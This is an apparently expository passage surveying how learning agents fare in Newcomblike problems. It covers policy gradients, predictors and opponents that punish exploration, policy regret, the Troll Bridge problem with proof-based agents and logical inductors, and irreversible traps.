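Bell and colleagues left open what happens to policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of deriving them from action values. Their version of Newcomb's problem is simple enough to work out. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the parameter that the learner adjusts. The ordinary policy gradient compares the two actions under the current policy:

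p(1 − p) · [10p − (5 + 10p)] = −5p(1 − p)

This is always negative, so on average the learner moves towards two-boxing. It does so without forced exploration, because its policy is already random. *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* proves that REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, tries every action infinitely often in ordinary bandits, though the proof doesn't cover environments that respond to the policy.

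Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, who credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing this kind of setting, derive the full gradient. It has two additional terms, one for the effect of the policy on rewards and one for its effect on transitions. In Newcomb's problem, only the reward term matters. Raising p by a small amount raises the payoff of both actions by 10 times that amount, so the term equals 10p(1 − p). The total is

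−5p(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p) = 5p(1 − p)

which is positive, and the learner moves towards one-boxing.

Basu and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that seek stability, using a small grid world, 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations. Their method reached an average return of about 18, while one of the older methods stayed near 0 and the other did not notably improve. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. It allows a remaining error of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards, which is the same order as the largest possible total reward. The method also requires knowledge of how rewards and transitions change with the policy, which an agent facing an unfamiliar predictor wouldn't have.

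Ordinary gradient methods also approach stability with several learners in games where a single function tracks every player's incentives. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* that at least one set of policies reached during training is approximately stable, though it may not be the last.

### Stability without convergence

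A learner whose policy never settles can still be stable on average. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers a mixture of policies. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. The mixture is globally stable if no single policy would get more reward, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies produce.

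Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always achieves a weaker property, local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly to small changes in the policy. After T rounds, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√T. Local stability weights each situation by how often the agent's policies reach it, so mistakes in rarely reached situations count little or not at all. Mandal constructs a problem that has a locally stable mixture but no mixture that is even close to globally stable. Approximate global stability is achievable if the policy has only a limited effect on transitions.

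### More demanding predictors and language models

An environment can also respond to what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises Newcomblike decision processes to include such environments. One of its environments stores a copy of the agent and uses it to compute how the agent would behave if every past reward had been zero.

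An agent that already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy can avoid the learning problem by comparing whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent did this successfully on Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus in tests reported in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026).

Training in such environments may also change what a language model says about decision theory. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is always to defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on dilemmas of this kind.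 In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. The model's stated opinion may differ from how it would choose in an unfamiliar problem.

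## How can predictors and opponents punish an agent for exploring?

An environment can respond to how often an agent takes each action, and also to exploration itself. When the philosopher Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he added in a note that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that someone will consciously randomise, for example by tossing a coin.

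Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls emptying the box for anyone who randomises an unmotivated restriction, about as odd as emptying it for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. But Neal's own analysis suggests a motive, which is that randomising breaks the correlation between choice and prediction that the evidential argument for one-boxing relies on. Suppose you decide to one-box with probability 0.8, and the predictor knows this but can't foresee the random draw. You can work out that it expects you to one-box and has filled the box, so the result of the draw gives you no evidence about what is inside.

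An ε-explorer randomises in every round, if only to decide whether to explore. How much it earns depends on how strictly the predictor applies Nozick's clause. Neal also mentions a lenient predictor that responds only to whether the probability of one-boxing, p, is above or below one half. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, describes another, which fills the box with probability p, so that the average payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, split evenly between the two choices, the average payoffs are:

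| When the predictor fills the closed box | Agent usually one-boxes | Agent usually two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the agent never randomises | $5 | $995 |
| Only in rounds when the agent one-boxes without exploring | $990,005 | $995 |
| Whenever p is above ½ | $1,000,005 | $995 |
| With probability p | $995,005 | $5,995 |

Under the strictest rule, the agent loses the million even in rounds when it doesn't explore, and reducing ε doesn't help unless it reaches zero. If the predictor empties the box only in exploratory rounds, an agent that already one-boxes keeps nearly all the money. Exploration is supposed to correct the mistake of an agent that starts out two-boxing, but that agent one-boxes only when exploring, when the box is empty, so it never discovers the million.

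With the two lenient predictors, an established one-boxer loses little or nothing by exploring. But a value learner still moves towards two-boxing, as in Bell and colleagues' version of the problem.

### What an observer can see

Predictors and opponents can punish different things depending on whether they know the agent's probabilities, the action it is about to take, or its reason for acting.

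An observer that knows only the probabilities can punish a policy but can't single out exploratory actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, illustrate this with EXP3, a bandit algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and updates it from past results. An opponent can run the same calculation and set each arm's loss equal to its current probability, so the arm EXP3 favours has the highest loss. EXP3's probabilities converge to equal values, and with two arms it loses about ½ per round forever. If a player always pulled the same arm, its average loss would shrink to zero.

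An observer that also knows the random seed can predict each action. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of information, namely the agent's source code, the exact state of its machine, and any outside random input, such as a video stream or a hardware random number generator. They describe a problem in which an agent can take a certain ½ or gamble on an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain ½, and 0 otherwise. If the environment predicts exploration, the gamble pays 0 whenever the agent tries it, so the agent learns to avoid it and loses ½ each time it explores. If the environment predicts only the agent's usual choice, an exploratory gamble pays 1. The agent then switches to gambling, after which the gamble pays 0. The agent learns more easily in this problem when the environment can predict exploration.

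An environment can also predict actions by running a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that take their random numbers from a shared, fixed pool, so that identically trained copies always act alike. In one of its environments, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In the other rounds, the environment computes whether the agent would push the button if there were one, and gives it −1 if so and 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per round and never pushing averages 0.5. Exploration can't reveal that never pushing is better, because pushing always earns the higher reward when there is a button, and the penalty comes in rounds when the agent's action makes no difference. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24.

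An observer that knows why the agent acted can treat exploratory actions differently from deliberate ones. The best-known example is a troll that attacks the agent only when it crosses a bridge to explore. *Musings on Exploration* argues that nearly every bandit algorithm has something an observer could target, such as a random draw or a high estimated value of information. Its author thought one exception might be Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the learner's beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this is still randomising, and the author agreed that an observer could punish any action other than the highest-ranked one.

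### An opponent that never forgives

An opponent that remembers the agent's past actions can punish exploration without predicting it. For example, the two might play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). The opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever.

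Suppose the agent usually cooperates and explores with probability ε = 0.05, choosing evenly between the two actions. It defects by accident with probability 0.025 per round, so the first accident comes after 40 rounds on average. Cooperation has about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Lowering ε to 0.005 only extends the average to 400 rounds. Reducing exploration over time doesn't prevent the accident either, if the agent still explores every action infinitely often.

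In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the agent cooperates for 39 rounds, defects in round 40, and then keeps defecting for the remaining 960 because the opponent does. Ignoring later exploration, it earns 39 × 3 + 5 + 960 = 1,082, compared with 3,000 if it had never defected. It may also draw the wrong conclusion. Defecting earned 5 when cooperating earned 3, and now it earns 1 when cooperating earns 0, so a learner that compares actions round by round will find that defection was always better. A learner that tracks the opponent's behaviour could notice the change, but too late to restore cooperation.

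*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for agents dealing with unfamiliar partners, includes partners of this kind. Some stop cooperating after one defection and others after two. An agent can't tell in advance which kind it has met, and defecting to find out ends cooperation with the stricter kind, so it does better to cooperate. The explorer above would take 80 rounds on average to defect twice, which ends cooperation even with the more tolerant kind.

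### Opponents that forgive

Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, is much more forgiving. An accidental defection earns the agent 5, but the opponent retaliates in the next round and the agent gets 0. Each isolated accident therefore lowers the agent's total over the two rounds from 6 to 5. With ε = 0.05, its average payoff is about 2.97 per round.

If both players use tit-for-tat and both explore, an accident starts a series of alternating retaliations that lasts until another accident interrupts it. In the long run, each player cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 per round, however small ε is.

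Win-stay, lose-shift recovers better from accidental defections. A player using this strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they didn't. After an accidental defection, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. With the payoffs above, the accidental defector gets 5 and then 1, the same total as for two rounds of cooperation. An agent that discounts later rewards even slightly would therefore gain by defecting on purpose.

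Win-stay, lose-shift works better when defection is less tempting. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners with ε-exploration in a game where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Each learner saw both players' previous moves. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor γ is greater than c/(b − c), which is ½ when b = 3 and c = 1. In simulations, learners reliably arrived at this strategy, while exploratory noise easily disrupted grim trigger. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium, because a patient learner does better against it by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting. When learners chose among whole strategies, they moved first to tit-for-tat and then to a more generous version that sometimes cooperates after a defection.

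*Learned Collusion* (2023) finds that high rates of exploration let two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma escape mutual defection, but also make cooperation harder to sustain.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

Ordinary regret is misleading in games like these. It measures how much more the agent would have earned by always taking some other action, assuming the opponent would have made the same moves. In the run against grim trigger, the opponent cooperated for the first 40 rounds. On this measure, always defecting would have earned 40 × 5 + 960 = 1,160, so the agent's regret is only 78. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first round, so always defecting would actually have earned 1,004.

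Arora and colleagues define policy regret to correct this. They work with losses, but in terms of rewards the two measures are:

- Ordinary regret: the maximum over a of E[ Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, a) ] − E[ Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]
- Policy regret: the maximum over a of E[ Σ rₜ(a, …, a) ] − E[ Σ rₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]

Here Xₜ is the agent's action in round t, and the reward rₜ can depend on every action so far. Policy regret compares the agent's total reward with what it would have earned by taking one action in every round, with the opponent responding to those choices. In the run above, policy regret is 3,000 − 1,082 = 1,918. If the game continues, ordinary regret stays at 78 while policy regret grows by 2 per round.

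An agent can even lower its ordinary regret by lowering its own reward. If it provokes the opponent into making all actions equally bad, no alternative looks better than what it did. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first action yields a reward of ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second yields p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first action gets a reward of ¾ and has a regret of ¼, while one that always takes the second has zero regret but gets a reward of only ¼.

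Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive opponent. Any algorithm takes some action y in the first round with positive probability p. An opponent can then impose a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is p in each later round, while an algorithm that always took some other action would lose nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its later actions don't affect its losses. The algorithm can't learn to avoid the loss, because it made the only choice that mattered before it had any information.

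The player can learn if the opponent's response depends only on the last m actions. The player divides the game into batches longer than m, repeats a single action throughout each batch, and gives the average result to an ordinary bandit algorithm as though it were one round. Only the first m rounds of each batch reflect the player's earlier behaviour. With EXP3 and suitably long batches, policy regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds, so policy regret per round shrinks to zero. The player doesn't need to know m, though the bound gets worse as m increases.

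Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, so m is 1. If the player repeats one action throughout each batch of 50 rounds, defecting earns an average of at most 1.08 per round, because only the first defection can earn 5. Cooperating earns an average of at least 2.94, even if the previous batch was all defection. The player therefore learns to cooperate, whereas one-round experiments would have favoured defection. Batches do not help against grim trigger, because its memory has no limit.

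### When randomness protects the agent

Unpredictability can also be useful. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. An opponent that can predict a deterministic agent beats it every time. If the agent tosses a fair coin that the opponent can't predict, it wins half the time whatever the opponent does. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) points out that a coin Death can't predict likewise gives the agent a chance of escape in Death in Damascus.

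ε-exploration gives little of this protection. With ε = 0.1, the agent still plays its favourite side 95% of the time, so an opponent that knows the favourite wins 95% of rounds. Only ε = 1 would produce an even mixture, and the agent would then no longer use what it had learned. Some games also call for an uneven mixture, which uniformly random exploration can't provide at any rate.

Randomness is less useful when an opponent can exploit the agent's past choices. For example, an algorithm may choose at random which data to keep in fast memory, but an opponent that sees what it kept can request data it didn't keep. *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms*, by Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, proved that randomisation has severely limited power against such adaptive opponents.

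Whether an agent should be predictable depends on the other player. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent should be predictable to a partner in the prisoner's dilemma and unpredictable to an opponent in matching pennies. *Predictable Exploration* considers having the agent explore in a way that others can predict, which would show it what happens when it takes an action reliably. The post concedes, however, that exploring single actions this way would not lead the agent to the right random mixture in games that require one.

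### Are these fair tests?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that an environment designed to punish exploration is probably unfair. Randomised experiments are so important for learning about causes that we should not expect a learner to do well when it is punished for running them. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* likewise calls a problem unfair if a troll punishes a reinforcement learner for exploring.

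This defence is reasonable against an observer that punishes an agent's reasons, or an opponent that punishes an arbitrary first move. For every opponent that punishes one first move, there could be another that punishes the opposite move, and no agent can satisfy both. The defence is much weaker against grim trigger, which lets any steady cooperator earn 3 per round. Grim trigger treats accidental and deliberate defections alike, and the agent loses because its designer made it defect at random.

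Some real observers can see much of an agent's randomness. A language model usually samples its output from probabilities that its network calculates. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the same probabilities, and anyone who also has the seed and the same software setup can often reproduce the output. If the operator logs exploration steps, anyone with access to the logs can also tell which actions were caused by exploration.

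Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, though they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on this. Keeping the random seed secret stops others from predicting an exploratory action, but they can still react once they see it. For example, if a shop tries a random price cut, its competitors may start a price war without knowing or caring that the cut was an experiment.

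## Why does exploration fail in the Troll Bridge problem?

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can lose out without trying anything, whereas a competitor can only react to an experiment after it has happened. The rule meant to keep the agent's beliefs sensible instead leads it to prove that the better action ends in disaster.

The agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 if the troll destroys the bridge. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

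In the simplest version, the troll checks whether the agent's own logic, Peano arithmetic, is consistent:

```
World:
    U = −10   if A = cross and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent
    U = 10    if A = cross and Peano arithmetic is consistent
    U = 0     if A = stay
```

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it would prove that crossing is a good idea even if it wasn't. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, anyone who walks across gets 10.

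Demski's agent looks for provable payoffs and takes the action with the best one. It has an implicit chicken rule, so the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem doesn't fool it. Since it can easily prove that staying pays 0, its rule is essentially this:

```
Agent:
    cross   if Peano arithmetic proves "A = cross → U = 10"
    stay    otherwise
```

### The proof, line by line

Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

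1. Suppose C has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays 10.
4. Peano arithmetic then proves both that crossing pays 10 and that crossing pays −10. It follows that Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
5. Peano arithmetic can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross.
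6. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. So if C has a proof, C is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and the world, so Peano arithmetic proves □C → C.
8. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves C.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing pays 10, and it stays.

The order of the two suppositions matters. In the write-up of this version, Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that this step is not valid in general. If it were, Peano arithmetic could prove its own inconsistency. Supposing first that C has a proof, as above and in Demski's later versions, avoids this problem.

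Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying, not to the choice itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would collapse. It also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

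Armstrong also pointed out that the proof would fail if the agent crossed by default, meaning whenever its search found nothing. Demski replied that an agent's good sense should not depend on its default action, and that the troll can also destroy the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

### A ten-dollar bill that may be worthless

The same failure occurs in an older example without a troll. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, but the $10 bill is worthless if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it. A program that always takes the $10 bill gets $10, because Peano arithmetic is consistent and so cannot prove that the program does anything else.

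A modal agent does worse if it looks for proofs of better outcomes first. Let D be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, Peano arithmetic proves that it does not".

1. Suppose D has a proof. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that taking the $10 pays nothing.
2. Suppose the agent takes the $10. It must have found a proof that the $10 pays $10 or $5, because otherwise it would have stopped at the easy proof that the $5 pays $5.
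3. Peano arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for taking the $10, so it proves that the agent does not take it.
4. So if D has a proof, D is true, and by Löb's theorem D has a proof.

The agent therefore proves that taking the $10 earns nothing, and takes the $5. It takes the $10 only in models where the chicken rule has fired, and the bill is worthless in exactly those models.

The agent also has no warning that anything is wrong. It can prove exactly one payoff for each bill, which is normally a sign that a proof-based agent understands its situation.

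### Why probabilities do not help

An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross a bridge that is very probably safe. Demski's next agent uses probabilities and gives probability zero to anything its theory can disprove.

```
Agent:
    cross   if P(cross) = 0
    stay    if P(stay) = 0
    otherwise take the action with the higher conditional expected utility
    (if tied, stay)
```

The first line is a form of the chicken rule, and the troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that line. C again stands for "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

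1. Suppose C has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since the agent's probabilities respect logic, it expects −10 from crossing if that expectation is defined at all. It expects 0 from staying, so it did not cross because crossing looked better.
4. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, so the troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10.
5. So if C has a proof, C is true, and by Löb's theorem C has a proof.

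The agent becomes certain of C and stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters. Suppose the agent would lose only 0.000001 if the bridge were destroyed. An agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought its chance of success was better than about one in ten million. But step 3 requires only that the loss be worse than staying, so the proof still works and the agent still refuses to cross.

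Even great confidence in its own logic does not help the agent. Suppose it thinks the first line has only a one in a billion chance of firing. Once it has the proof, it believes it will cross only if that line fires, so it gives crossing a probability of at most one in a billion. It computes the conditional expected utility of crossing from only the cases where it crosses, and in all of them the troll destroys the bridge.

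### Adding random exploration

Forced exploration makes the agent cross the bridge, but it can't show the agent that the bridge holds, because exploring is also a bad reason to cross. The chain of rules from the chicken rule to random exploration suggests a corresponding troll that destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. This troll also destroys the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

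The agent now faces the problem repeatedly. In a small share of rounds, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it follows the same rules as before but breaks ties at random. Suppose there is a proof that crossing in a particular round yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It knows that staying yields more, so it must have crossed either to explore or because P(cross) = 0. The latter happens here only if its logic is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge in both cases. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

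Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds. If it crossed in all the other rounds, it would average 9.85 per round. By refusing, it averages −0.05, because it still crosses in half of its exploratory rounds and loses 10 each time. It never makes the deliberate crossings that would prove its belief wrong. It crosses only when it explores, and the bridge always collapses then, so its experience supports the belief.

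### Does a logical inductor find the proof?

Demski makes a stronger claim, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 in nearly every round, then find the proof one day and stop. *Troll Bridge* leaves out the argument, but an earlier post by Demski, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), sketches one for a similar agent. In the sketch, the agent gets 10 for crossing, 5 for staying, and 0 for crossing to explore. It uses the market's prices on an early day to choose a policy for a much later day, n.

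1. Suppose that by the early day the market has a proof that crossing on day n pays 0.
2. Suppose the agent crosses on day n anyway.
3. If n is large enough, the early prices roughly agree with what the market has proved, so the chosen policy is to stay. The agent must therefore be exploring.
4. The troll destroys the bridge, and crossing pays 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, for all large enough n there is a proof that crossing pays 0.

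The agent then refuses to cross except when it explores, even if its market began with a strong belief that crossing was best. Choosing the policy on an earlier day only delays this, because that day also gets later as n grows, and the market eventually finds the proof.

abramdemski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments, warning that both "large enough" and Löb's theorem need great care here. He suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its influence at once if the market became certain of every sentence as soon as it had a proof.

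Alex Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examines this case, with payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for a collapse. Whether the agent keeps crossing depends on how the market treats proofs. If a sentence's price jumps to $1 when its proof appears, the agent probably stops crossing, as Demski expected.

The original logical induction algorithm has a loophole that can lead to the same result. It scales down a trader's bets to keep possible losses within a budget. But a trader that bets on a proved sentence cannot lose, so the algorithm does not limit the size of the bet. When a proof appears that crossing fails, a trader with almost no money can bet an enormous amount on the proved sentence and overwhelm the wealthy trader. A proof that crossing fails would therefore make the agent stay, which is the step that the argument from Löb's theorem needs.

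This loophole also undermines Garrabrant's argument about the five-and-ten problem. Once the market proves that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader can place a huge bet on it and overwhelm the wealthy trader that was holding the price down. Appel concludes that the argument is invalid as it stands, but suspects that the right ordering of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either bill.

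### A trader that keeps the agent crossing

Appel's remedy limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell at once, based on the trader's budget and its results so far. A wealthy trader, which Appel calls the enforcer, then keeps the expected utility of crossing above the 0.5 that the agent gets for staying. It buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and it will spend up to all its money to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents.

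To stop the agent from crossing, the other traders would have to take all of the enforcer's money. But they would have to sell it shares at no more than 51 cents each, and each share pays $1 whenever the agent crosses deliberately, so they lose money on average. If the enforcer starts with enough money, it very probably never runs out, and the agent keeps crossing except when it explores. The enforcer thus keeps the agent taking the better action, unlike the wealthy trader in Garrabrant's example, which kept the agent from taking it.

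Appel's argument has two gaps. First, it relies on a version of the "gambler's ruin" result, which states that a gambler who keeps making losing bets eventually goes broke. Appel expects this version to hold but does not prove it. Second, the argument assumes that news of successful crossings arrives no later than news of collapses. If it arrived later, the enforcer could go bankrupt.

The limit on trades works because, even if a proof that crossing fails appeared, the enforcer could keep the price up and the agent would cross anyway. The proof would not make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem does not yield it.

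### Is it safe to take logic less seriously?

Limiting trades is one way to make an agent's beliefs respect logic only loosely. Another is to treat a sentence as established when its probability reaches 95%. In a comment under *Musings on Exploration*, Demski reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails under this weaker standard. Part of the reason is that Q can miss the threshold even when P and "if P then Q" both meet it. If each has a probability of 95%, the probability of Q may be as low as 90%.

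In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls the loose approach "worryingly unprincipled". Looser beliefs give other traders free money, so the agent should tighten them by every ordinary standard of good reasoning. Yet tightening them here makes the agent's choice much worse, and no general principle explains why this case should be an exception.

The limited market is technically no longer a logical inductor, because a trader that rapidly increased its bets on settled sentences could exploit it. Appel reports that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it, so this may matter little in practice, but calls the solution "horribly hacky".

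A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed that the agent stop thinking about the bridge before it finds the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early. But the agent also needs to think for a while before its other beliefs become reliable, so stopping too soon might lead it to make worse mistakes elsewhere.

### Why an ordinary learner is different

Exploration can also fail for a reinforcement learner that explores at random and does no logical reasoning. Suppose the learner initially values crossing at −1 and staying at 0. It crosses only to explore, the bridge collapses each time, and its estimate for crossing falls towards −10. But if it initially values crossing at 5, it crosses deliberately, gets 10, and keeps crossing. If it explores in 1% of rounds, its average payoff per crossing is about 9.9, because deliberate crossings far outnumber exploratory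 ones.

This learner avoids the bridge only because its starting estimate was low or it has seen the bridge collapse. The logical agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and in the versions without random exploration, it never sees a collapse.

The troll could block every learner by also destroying the bridge when an agent crosses without a record of successful crossings, since no agent could then build up such a record. But Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner that avoids something that hurts it every time. In *Troll Bridge* itself, however, the agent inevitably refuses to cross, even though it seems that it could cross safely if it chose to.

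### Is the troll unfair?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that it is unfair to punish randomised experiments, as Troll Bridge does. Appel suggests that even a person might never learn to cross if the troll destroyed the bridge whenever the person thought, "I feel like doing something unusual."

Appel's argument is a good defence of an ordinary learner and partly covers the agent that explores at random, but it doesn't cover the earlier versions, in which the agent runs no experiments. In the version with P(cross) = 0, the troll responds to a rule that never fires if the agent's logic is sound. Only the agent's own proof stops it from crossing for a good reason.

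Some supporters of proof-based decision theory defend the agent's reasoning. One commenter argues, roughly, that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its logic is consistent, which is possible only if its logic is inconsistent. The commenter concludes that the bridge will collapse, so the agent had better stay.

Demski grants that refusing to cross is not obviously unreasonable for an agent that needs proof before it acts. That defense doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, because it can take a calculated risk. Its reasoning is circular, since it thinks crossing would be a sign of madness only because it has already decided not to cross.

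Demski compares this to a chess player who can force checkmate by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only a poor player would endanger the queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and so rejects the winning move. Demski later conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence that more mistakes will follow. But this reasoning fails if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to make those mistakes.

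### The Smoking Lesion with a logical cause

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault in the agent would lead it to take an action and would also cause harm. The lesion makes a person smoke and causes cancer, while inconsistent logic makes the agent cross and provokes the troll. An agent that treats its action as evidence of the fault therefore avoids the action, even though the action doesn't cause the fault. The comparison suggests that proof-based agents closely resemble evidential ones, because both evaluate an action by assuming they take it and working out what follows, given what they know.

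The tickle defence of EDT fails in Troll Bridge because an agent cannot establish that its own logic is consistent, even if it knows its code well, so crossing can still seem to reveal something new. Demski, who has often defended EDT against similar examples, says those defences fail against Troll Bridge.

Eisenstat identified the faulty step in an earlier version of the problem that had no troll. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents this version as a pair of short programs, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. The proof assumes that the agent takes the risky action, then infers that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded. Eisenstat calls this "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. A causal model avoids this step by setting the action from outside, but nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for logic.

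The inference is still correct for a bystander who knows the agent's code. If the bystander sees the agent step onto the bridge, they should conclude that its logic has failed and take cover. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* points out that the agent is using an observer's reasoning to make its own choice.

Garrabrant's conjecture, named in Eisenstat's title, was that the length of a proof might separate real consequences of an action from spurious ones, but Eisenstat's example defeats this idea too. If the agent's search has a length limit, there is a short proof that the risky action pays 0. There is also a proof that it pays 10, because the agent never takes the action, which makes any claim about its payoff vacuously true. That proof must be longer than the limit, since the agent would otherwise find it and take the action. A rule that favors the shorter proof would therefore wrongly select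 the payoff of 0.

### Keeping the chicken rule or giving it up

Every version of the problem exploits some form of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which Demski considers a much more common problem. Benson-Tilsen's theorem that certain agents must play chicken does not apply here, because it assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, whereas in Troll Bridge the payoff also depends on why the agent crosses.

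Demski's preferred solution is to give the agent a separate estimate of each action's payoff, instead of calculating it from conditional probabilities. Suppose this estimate is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent found a proof that crossing pays −10, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the separate estimate could stay at 10 and the agent would still cross. The troll would leave the bridge alone because the agent crossed after judging that crossing was best. Proving that crossing pays −10 would then not make it true, so Löb's theorem would not produce the proof.

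Since the proof never appears, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10. This matters to Demski, who argues that an agent whose two estimates differ will accept bets certain to lose money. In this design, the estimates would differ only in a situation that never arises. Demski has not built such an agent, and it is unclear how the agent would learn estimates that match its conditional expectations in practice but need not follow every proof.

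The troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever an agent crosses based on an estimate that differs from its conditional expectation. Demski thinks this would make the problem impossible rather than reveal a mistake. Evidential agents already refuse to cross, and the troll would punish any agent that reasoned differently and crossed.

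## What does mandatory exploration cost when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that explores by crossing the troll's bridge loses 10 when the bridge collapses, but the bridge is standing again in the next round. Other mistakes are permanent. A trap is an action or state that causes a loss the agent can never recover. Defecting against an opponent that never forgives is a mild example. *Musings on Exploration* lists worse exploratory actions: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

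### What the usual guarantees assume

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent receives a reward of 1 per round for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by taking an action that might trap it, so every learning algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two.

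Most proofs that a learner will do well rule this out in advance, in one of three ways:

- They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, as Singh and colleagues do for Q-learning.
- They return the agent to its starting state at the end of each episode.
- They compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent in a trap counts as performing perfectly.

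Proofs about bandits usually assume bounded rewards, which limit what a single pull can cost.

Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret of the third kind for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. They find good actions by trying every action, including the fatal ones.

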